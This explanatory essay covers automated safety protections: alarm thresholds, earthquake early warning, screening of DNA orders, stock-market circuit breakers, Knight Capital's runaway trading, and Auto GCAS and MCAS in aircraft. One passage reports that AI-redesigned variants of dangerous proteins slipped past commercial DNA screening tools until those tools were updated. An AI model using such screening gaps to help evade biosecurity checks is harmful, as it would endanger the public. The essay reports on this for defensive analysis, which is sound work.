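Safety engineers measure misses and false alarms separately. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, concentrates on misses, where a protection fails to act when needed. For protections needed no more than once a year, the standard has four levels. The lowest covers failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the highest between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Sprinklers, which fail to operate in about 8% of the fires large enough to activate them, would fall within the lowest level.

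Many of these failures go unnoticed until an emergency. Suppose a safety valve jams once in 50 years on average and an engineer tests it every year. A jam will last about half a year before anyone finds it, so there is roughly a 1% chance that the valve is jammed at any given moment. Monthly tests would reduce this to less than 0.1%.

The other measure is spurious action, usually counted as needless activations per year. IEC 61508 classes such a failure as "safe" because it puts the equipment into its safe state, and sets no numerical limit on how often it may happen. That is reasonable for a factory press, which can stop at any time without hurting anyone, but less so for a power grid, where a needless disconnection could cut power to someone's ventilator.

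### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake early warning is a good test of the threshold rule because there is almost no time for review. The system detects earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. An earthquake sends out weak waves at about 6 km a second and more destructive waves at about 3.5 km a second. Seismometers near the epicentre detect the faster waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and size, and an electronic message overtakes the destructive waves. If the message goes out eight seconds after the earthquake starts, people within 28 km get no warning, and a city 100 km away gets about 20 seconds.

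Waiting for data from more stations would make the estimate more reliable, but every extra second would leave another 3.5 km without warning. The threshold therefore also affects how many people are warned too late.

On Japan's high-speed rail network, the Shinkansen, an earthquake alarm cuts the power to the overhead lines, and the trains' emergency brakes come on without a decision by the driver. A train that brakes from 300 km/h, losing about 3 km/h every second, needs about 100 seconds to stop. Twenty seconds of braking would slow it only to about 240 km/h but would still remove over a third of its kinetic energy.

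The Shinkansen's record is good but not perfect. During the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake in March 2011, no Shinkansen carrying passengers derailed, although a test train did. In 2004, a passenger train near the epicentre of an earthquake in Niigata derailed at about 200 km/h, though nobody aboard died. The strong shaking had come too soon after the alarm for the brakes to slow the train much.

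The Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues the country's public earthquake alerts, has had both misses and false alarms. In 2011 its software underestimated the Tohoku earthquake, and Tokyo received no public warning before the shaking. In August 2013 the agency warned of a major earthquake in western Japan after its software misread noise from a seabed sensor during a tiny tremor, and railways stopped trains. In January 2018 the software treated two modest, widely separated earthquakes as one large one.

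A needless stop delays passengers and can throw standing ones off balance, but it does far less harm than a high-speed derailment. Suppose it delays 100,000 people by 20 minutes and their time is worth $20 an hour, so C is about $670,000. Suppose also that a derailment would do $3 billion of harm, counting deaths, and that early braking prevents a derailment in 1% of real alarms. D is then $30 million, about 45 times C, and braking at once is worthwhile if more than about 2% of alarms are real. These figures are invented, but they show why a railway can reasonably accept many needless stops. Waiting for a human reviewer would use up most or all of the warning time and lose nearly all the benefit.

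The US Geological Survey runs ShakeAlert, an earthquake early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. The Bay Area's BART railway uses it to slow trains, and some water utilities use it to close valves. Closing the valve on a water tank can save water for firefighting, and reopening it takes little effort. Cutting off a city's gas would need stronger evidence, because workers may have to visit buildings one by one before turning it back on.

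On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent out an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* quotes a scientist who said that an alert requires data from at least four sensors, placed about 20 km apart. This requirement should stop a passing truck from causing an alert. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), however, the software misinterpreted data from five stations at once. Three gave false readings because of malfunctioning communications between Reno and the data centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth picked up local noise in a city. One communications problem therefore produced false readings at three of the four stations needed for an alert.

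ShakeAlert's human reviewers work after an alert goes out. After the false alert for a Nevada earthquake, staff on round-the-clock duty checked the data and established that there had been no earthquake. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that the cancellation came about an hour after the alert, which was soon enough to correct the public record but much too late to prevent a needless action.

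One such alert is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. A USGS geophysicist quoted by Aletihad knew of no earlier false alert like it, although ShakeAlert had sometimes overestimated the size or depth of real earthquakes. Members of Congress questioned both the false alert and the criteria for sending alerts in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). USGS plans to change how the software handles false triggers without slowing detection. Better checks on the communication links would probably help more than a higher magnitude threshold, since the phantom earthquake was already fairly large.

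### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Most of it goes into harmless research, but some sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many suppliers screen their orders. A human check fits easily into this process because the DNA can't harm anyone until the supplier has made and shipped it.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes how suppliers usually screen DNA orders. The supplier checks customers' identities when they open an account, and software checks the sequence in each order. If the software finds a "sequence of concern", staff look into who the customer is and what the DNA is for. They may search for the customer's publications or ask for proof of biosafety approval before deciding whether to fill the order.

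Since 2010, US guidance has recommended that the software compare stretches of the ordered DNA with databases of known organisms and flag a stretch if its closest match is to a regulated pathogen or toxin. The current guidance makes an exception if the stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism, because related organisms share many ordinary genes.

Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, tested six screening tools on a set of 999 DNA fragments built by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each tool caught at least 95% of the fragments of concern and classified at least 97% of all the fragments correctly. When one tool disagreed with NIST's label, the other five nearly always matched it, and a majority vote classified every fragment correctly.

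NIST had deliberately chosen clear cases, but *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* covers 1.1 million sequences, including those of pathogens' unregulated relatives. Four screening systems agreed on only a little over 80% of them. Voting can't settle a disagreement about what should count as dangerous, so the paper also sets out common criteria.

Half of the fragments in NIST's test were of concern, a far higher share than in real orders. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) ran their own system, SecureDNA, on orders for more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made. About one in 400 contained a controlled sequence that called for a refusal. Taken together, the six tools in the NIST test wrongly flagged about 1.1% of harmless fragments and missed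 about 1.5% of those of concern. At these error rates, about 99% of flags would be correct in NIST's test set, but only about 18% would be correct among real orders. The true figure for real orders could be higher or lower, because the harmless fragments in the test weren't a sample of what customers buy.

SecureDNA instead looks for exact matches to short stretches of controlled sequences, and its developers remove any stretch that also appears in a known harmless sequence. It would have refused 0.27% of the sequences, and about 93% of those refusals would have been correct. The 30 false alarms came from relatives or mutants of controlled viruses that were missing from the public database. Baum and colleagues report no misses among the controlled sequences in the sample. These are the developers' own figures, so an independent test would be more convincing.

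Even a correct flag shows only that an order contains a controlled sequence, and the customer may well be developing a vaccine. Baum and colleagues expect about 50 legitimate requests for controlled DNA a day worldwide, compared with about four wrongful refusals. Nobody knows how many orders come from people who intend harm, but such orders are probably far rarer than the one in 10,000 in the earlier example.

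This is a good reason to separate holding an order from refusing it. Software can hold a flagged order at once, since a day's delay does most customers little harm. Once the order is on hold, checking it adds almost no danger, so D is close to zero, and a person can take time to decide. Shipping first and checking later would be a mistake because the supplier can't reliably get the DNA back. With SecureDNA, a biosafety officer can also approve a laboratory's work with particular pathogens before the laboratory places an order, and the software then lets its orders through.

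#### What the reviewers cost and how often they are right

Following up on a flagged order is expensive. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite an estimate of £73 for checking the customer, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence. They compared two human experts with five AI models on profiles of 41 customers, using tasks such as confirming where a customer worked and whether the customer or institution was on a sanctions list. The experts were right 89.0% of the time and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The AI-assisted process cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's final review, compared with $14.04 for the human process.

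The researcher who established the correct answers knew which responses came from people and which from AI, so bias is possible. The study also measured only how well people and models gathered information, not whether they made the right decision about an order. Acelas and colleagues recommend leaving that decision to people. But even specialists with half an hour per customer got roughly one judgement in nine wrong, so the simple rule's assumption of a perfect reviewer clearly doesn't hold here.

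Laird and colleagues warn that false alarms can tire the people who review flagged orders and lead them to miss real threats. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that a system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if it lets the wrong order through. Together, these risks are a reason to set a fairly low threshold while making reviews cheaper and better.

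### AI-redesigned proteins

A screening tool's detection rate can fall even if nobody changes the tool. Most tools look for similarity to known threats, but AI can now design proteins whose sequences differ considerably from natural ones. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) studied whether screening could still recognise dangerous proteins redesigned in this way.

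In a computer-based study, researchers used AI to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of variants passed unnoticed before the software was updated. The researchers and the screening companies then developed and deployed improvements, and detection rose substantially. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the updated tools still missed 3% of the most dangerous sequences.

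It is unclear how many of the variants would have worked as real proteins, so the share that got through doesn't measure how many usable weapons the old software would have missed. But the study shows that a screening tool can become less effective as design software improves. Suppliers need to keep retesting their tools and check how many harmless orders each new version flags.

### The rules in 2026

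For years, screening DNA orders was voluntary in the United States. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that screening costs a DNA supplier money and delays orders, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale. In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules.

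The replacement came on 5 November 2026. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and institutions that break it can lose their funding.

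The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. If the screening service fails, the experiment will therefore usually be delayed, and no unscreened sequence will be made. That is a sensible default for most research, where waiting does little harm.

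Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend mandatory screening, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants lawmakers to combine them into one bill that covers every supplier. Many suppliers also want mandatory screening. American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for it, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

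The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own screening initiatives. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US requirements could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so the spread of screening depends heavily on whether that incentive is strong enough.

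The new policy will also need money and staff. NIST must write the standards and test the software, but its funding for this is uncertain. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomes the policy but expects it to greatly increase the workload of institutions' biosafety officers.

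## Limiting what an automated system may do

Better thresholds and extra sensors reduce wrong alarms but never eliminate them. Designers can also make the response milder, so that a wrong alarm does little damage. This lowers C, the harm from a wrong action in the rule for acting without waiting, so the machine can act on weaker evidence. In general, people should be able to tolerate an automated action even when the threat turns out not to exist. They should also be able to tolerate the worst the system could do by mistake, such as repeating an action many times.

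### Safe states

A stock exchange can enter a safe state at any moment, because it can stop trading for 15 minutes without doing much harm. An aircraft in flight has to land first. If its control software shuts down, the aircraft keeps moving, and a pilot or another computer has to fly it. The nearest thing to a safe state in the air is level flight well above the ground, which needs working engines and controls the whole time.

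Most safe states are safe only for a limited time. Closing a market for a month would be much worse than closing it for 15 minutes, because pension funds need to sell shares to pay pensions. A hospital running on backup generators is safe only until the fuel runs out. Designers therefore need to know how long the system can stay in its safe state and who will return it to normal operation.

If there is no safe state, switching the automation off may be as dangerous as leaving it on. A backup then has to take over immediately, without advance notice.

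### Ways to limit an action

How easily an action can be reversed depends on its scale as well as its type. For example, software that monitors a town's water for contamination might be able to close valves in the pipes. Closing one valve is easy to reverse, unlike emptying a reservoir, because an engineer can reopen it in minutes. Reopening 500 valves by hand could take days.

An authority limit might allow the software to close off at most two of the town's ten districts. The limit should apply to the total effect as well as to each action, since a program that may close only one valve at a time can still close all of them. Any such limit also reduces protection. If poison reaches five districts, the software can protect only two, and residents of the other three have to wait for a person to act.

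Another option is to make the action expire, so that the valves reopen after two hours unless an engineer confirms the contamination. This prevents a false alarm from cutting off the water all weekend when nobody is at work. However, if the contamination could kill people, the valves should stay closed while the software keeps calling engineers.

Designers can also have the software escalate in stages. It could take a second sample, then close one valve, then isolate a district, and ask a person before going further. Each stage gives people more time to notice a mistake but delays the full response, so staging wouldn't suit a train that has 20 seconds to brake before an earthquake's shaking arrives.

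A separate device could disconnect the software if it started closing valves faster than its limits allow. The device needs its own power supply, sensors and program to protect it from common-cause failures.

### How US market-wide circuit breakers work

The US stock market's circuit breakers use several of these limits. They halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls too far below its previous close. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the process works like this:

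1. Before the market opens, software calculates the index values that would represent falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close.
2. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading starts, the software receives a new index value every second and checks it against those levels.
3. If the index falls 7%, the software sends out a message, and the exchanges halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes. The options markets halt too.
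4. The exchanges then reopen each share with an auction, which collects orders to buy and sell and looks for one price that matches as many as possible.
5. If the index goes on to fall 13%, trading halts for another 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. They end automatically, and together they can stop the market for at most half an hour a day. The 20% halt can happen at any time. The mechanism cannot set prices or cancel anyone's losses.

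The market-wide circuit breaker depends on one index, the S&P 500. The MWCB Working Group considered several alternatives, including futures contracts, but preferred a broad index because a sudden rush of orders can distort the price of a single product. It recommended that a second organisation calculate the index independently as a backup.

Choosing the thresholds has taken several attempts. Exchanges introduced the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell 22.6% in one day. They set the triggers in points, so each trigger represented a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. The exchanges later raised the triggers, but a fall of only 4.54% still halted trading in October 1997. Trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the market reached the second trigger and closed for the day, down about 7%. In 1998 the exchanges switched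 to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. A fall of about 9% in May 2010 triggered none of these, which made the levels look too loose. The exchanges adopted the current levels in 2012.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current circuit breakers first halted the market in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Trading halted at | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
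| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

In each halt, the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The options markets had to cancel about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors trade futures on the S&P 500, had no automatic link to the halt message. Its staff waited on a conference call for the New York Stock Exchange to announce each halt, then stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

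The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The second conclusion is much harder to establish, because no one can observe how the market would have behaved without the halts.

### Can a circuit breaker speed up a crash?

Traders know a circuit breaker's thresholds in advance, so it may affect the market before it halts trading. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) examines this effect by using a mathematical model of investors trading a stock with and without a circuit breaker.

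Suppose the market is down 6.5% and a fund needs to raise cash soon. If the market falls another half a percentage point, trading will halt for 15 minutes and the fund won't be able to sell, whatever news arrives. That gives it a reason to sell now. Other investors also want to hold fewer shares going into a halt, so the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers willing to risk being unable to sell. The lower price brings the halt closer and gives the remaining holders even more reason to sell, which traders call the magnet effect.

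Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen's group then looked at trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini futures, which closely track the S&P 500. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading increased, and prices became more likely to drop sharply, all of which fits the model. However, a market close to a 7% fall has usually just had terrible news, which could make it volatile with or without a circuit breaker. Nobody can rerun the real market without the circuit breaker, as Chen's group can with their model.

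The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These near misses are weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely but not certain. March 2020 was also a poor test. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March sellers had about one second of regular trading to react. Only the halt on 18 March followed a gradual fall, which lasted a couple of hours.

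*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a 2022 paper from the World Federation of Exchanges, offers more direct evidence against the magnet effect. It used detailed records of trades and price quotes, and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the March halts. After the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The federation's press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, also reports that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share. The researchers also compared companies just inside the S&P 500 with companies just outside it, but the halts stopped trading in both groups, so this comparison can't show the effect of the halts.

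Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period to help remove changes that would have happened anyway. Right after trading resumed, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first. The magnet effect happens before a halt, while their main findings concern what happens afterwards, so a circuit breaker could both speed up a fall and help the market recover.

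The two more favourable assessments came from groups with an interest in the conclusion. The working group judged rules that the exchanges had written, and its industry advisers came from firms such as Citadel Securities and Jane Street, which trade heavily on those exchanges. The World Federation of Exchanges is the exchanges' industry group. Exchanges earn money from trading, which gives them a reason to avoid unnecessary halts, but they have little reason to announce that their safeguard made a crash worse.

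The magnet effect seems more plausible when the thresholds are tight. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a first threshold of 5% and a second, at 7%, that closed the market for the day, although its market was normally more volatile than the American one. The circuit breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and regulators then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed the market's adjustment to new information. The US rules of 1997 had a similar flaw. Their second trigger was close to the first and closed the market for the day, and many people in the industry thought this may have encouraged selling after the first halt. The MWCB Working Group draws no conclusion about whether today's 20% threshold might have this effect, because the market has never come near it.

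Chen recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets, and thinks regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a related conclusion with another model, in which a halt triggered by volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price. But a more complex trigger would be harder for traders and regulators to predict and check.

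Chen also suspects that the market would have been fine without the halts of March 2020, since it showed no obvious signs of breaking down. If so, all four halts were unnecessary, and investors lost an hour of trading over eight trading days. That is a modest loss for four wrong decisions affecting the whole US stock market.

### The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

A far shorter pause may have been enough on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the flash crash. That afternoon, a fund manager was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program's main limit was its selling rate, set at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

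That limit loosened as the market became more disorderly. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If volume tripled, it would sell 5,400, even if much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion. The figures come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the two main US market regulators, as quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010).

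At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the sell program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, which suggests that a shortage of buyers was a large part of the problem. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing makes it likely that it helped.

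The pause applied only to the futures, and some individual shares still fell as low as one cent. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but worried that five seconds might be too short after major news. Five seconds may be enough for trading programs to place new orders, but people need longer to find out what has happened and decide what to do.

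### Knight Capital: a limit that nothing enforced

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it couldn't stop its own software. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that ran its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted them and never tested the function again. The new code used the same on-switch as the old function.

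When the market opened, orders that used this switch reached the eighth server and started the old function, which kept sending orders without registering that it had finished. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the firm's limits or raise an alarm when one was broken, and it ran slowly during heavy trading. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from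 the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that was collecting the unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Even a cut-off of $200 million would have stopped the trading in less than a minute and a half. Knight already knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it had one for some of one trading group's strategies.

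A year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data. It fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC later fined the firm $12 million, in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to have controls of this kind.

### Putting a number on automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to illustrate a general formula:

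expected loss = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by producing a wrong order. P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S|H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs.

One of their examples is a bank that uses AI to approve loans. The system fails in 3% of decisions, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures get through because hardly anyone checks the decisions, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per decision. If reviewers catch 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225. The formula usefully separates making failures rarer from stopping them before they do harm. Knight needed to do both but had almost completely neglected the second.

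The formula works less well when Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight itself. They take a reported loss of $440 million, estimate that Knight could have lost at most $500 million, and set the middle term at 0.9. Solving for P(F) gives about 0.98, which they take to mean that each software deployment was almost certain to fail. But $440 million is the loss from one event, not an expected loss, which averages over all possible outcomes. By the same reasoning, a $500,000 house that suffered $440,000 of fire damage would have been almost certain to catch fire. Using the SEC's figure of $460 million gives a P(F) of 1.02, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1.

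How much is worth spending on controls depends partly on P(F). Srivastava and Sah assume that better oversight would have reduced the middle term from 0.9 to 0.15, which would cut the expected loss by 83% whatever the value of P(F). With their P(F) of 0.98, the saving is about $370 million per deployment. If only one deployment in 1,000 failed this badly, the saving would be $375,000. A control that costs a few million dollars a year might still be worthwhile then, if the firm deployed new software often enough.

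The second weakness matters more in emergencies. The formula assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails and its wrong output goes through. A fuller version of the model includes the financial cost of human oversight, but not the harm oversight can cause by delaying a correct action.

Suppose a safety valve at a chemical plant closes needlessly once every ten years, at a cost of $100,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Requiring an operator's approval prevents 80% of these mistakes and reduces the loss to $2,000. According to the formula, approval is clearly safer. But suppose the plant also has a real surge in pressure once a century, and that waiting for the operator turns half of these surges into a $5 million explosion. The delay then adds $25,000 a year, and the total is $27,000 instead of $10,000. To account for this, the formula would need a second part:

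P(T) × P(L|T,A) × E[S|L]

Here T is a real threat and L is the harm caused by responding too late. More automation tends to reduce this part of the formula and increase the original part.

Like the ten-level scale, the formula gives a whole system a single level of automation. Srivastava and Sah suggest that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have lowered Knight's A from 0.9 to 0.3. But a kill switch that trips by itself is also automation. Knight had automated its trading but not the means of stopping it, and people were too slow to stop it in time.

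### Auto GCAS: a protection that waits

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so automatic flight protections need other limits. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the jet is about to fly into the ground, for example because the pilot is disoriented, is concentrating too hard on a target or has passed out in a tight turn. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system, which entered service in 2014.

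Its engineers had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because F-16s fly for thousands of hours between near-crashes, so a system that often interfered with normal flying could easily cause more accidents than it prevented. Pilots would also switch it off, losing its protection.

Auto GCAS uses a stored terrain map and repeatedly calculates the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. It takes over only when waiting any longer would mean that path no longer cleared the ground by a safe margin, which is later than most pilots would pull up. It then performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot, who can also override it. If it acts by mistake, the jet usually levels its wings and climbs for a few seconds, which is about the safest state available to a fighter.

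In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. His jet dived from about 17,000 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at under 9,000 feet and pulled the jet out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. Both organizations have an interest in a high count, but many cases are fairly easy to judge, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering in time.

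### MCAS: a small action, repeated

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system with much weaker limits. The jet's large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

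Boeing originally planned to let MCAS move the tail by up to 0.6° at a time, but raised this to 2.5° during development so that the system could also work at lower speeds. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns. However, if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could move the tail again, and there was no limit on how many times it could do this.

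On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21° too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that relying on one sensor had made MCAS vulnerable to a false reading. It also found that the designers had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, that manuals and training left MCAS out, and that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor.

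Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft the evening before Flight 610, did this, and landed safely. But the crew of Flight 610 had to work out that they needed the cut-off switches while dealing with several alarms and a system nobody had told them about.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading activated MCAS, and all 157 people aboard died. In their 2022 final report, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part but thought the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions.

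Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020 with three main changes to MCAS. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5°. It can act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. A sensor fault can therefore disable MCAS, but pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

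## When automatic protections interact

A protection can have a well-chosen threshold and strict limits and still contribute to a disaster, because other protections respond to what it does. For example, a power line that carries too much current overheats and may sag into trees, so a relay disconnects it. The current then shifts to neighbouring lines. If this overloads them, their relays disconnect them too. The failure can spread until a whole city loses power, even though every relay worked as intended and no line was damaged.

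The rule for acting without waiting compares the harm from one wrong action with the harm from one delay. It works badly here, because the harm from disconnecting a line depends on how many other lines disconnect at the same time, which a single relay can't measure.

### Perrow and Leveson on system accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. This and other readings misled the operators, who cut back the flow of emergency cooling water, which had started automatically.

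Perrow argued that accidents like this happen in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Coupling is tight when one event quickly leads to the next, with little spare time or equipment for interrupting the sequence. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so staff usually have time to correct a timetabling error. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow thought that in such a system, some small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

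He also doubted that extra safety devices would help much, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He recommended giving up technologies, such as nuclear power, that could cause catastrophic accidents and had alternatives.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. She set out her STAMP model (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in a 2004 paper and later in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In this model, safety depends on enforcing constraints, such as keeping the voltage on a grid below the level at which generators disconnect. Software, operators, managers and regulators all act as controllers. They give commands, receive feedback, and rely on a process model, Leveson's term for a controller's representation of the thing it controls. An accident can happen when that representation is wrong, even if nothing has broken.

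One of Leveson's examples is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Most likely, sensors in the lander's legs registered the jolt of the legs unfolding, and the software interpreted this as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such a signal, and the software followed its specification, so more reliable parts wouldn't have helped. To find such problems in advance, an analyst using Leveson's approach goes through each command and asks what happens if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon.

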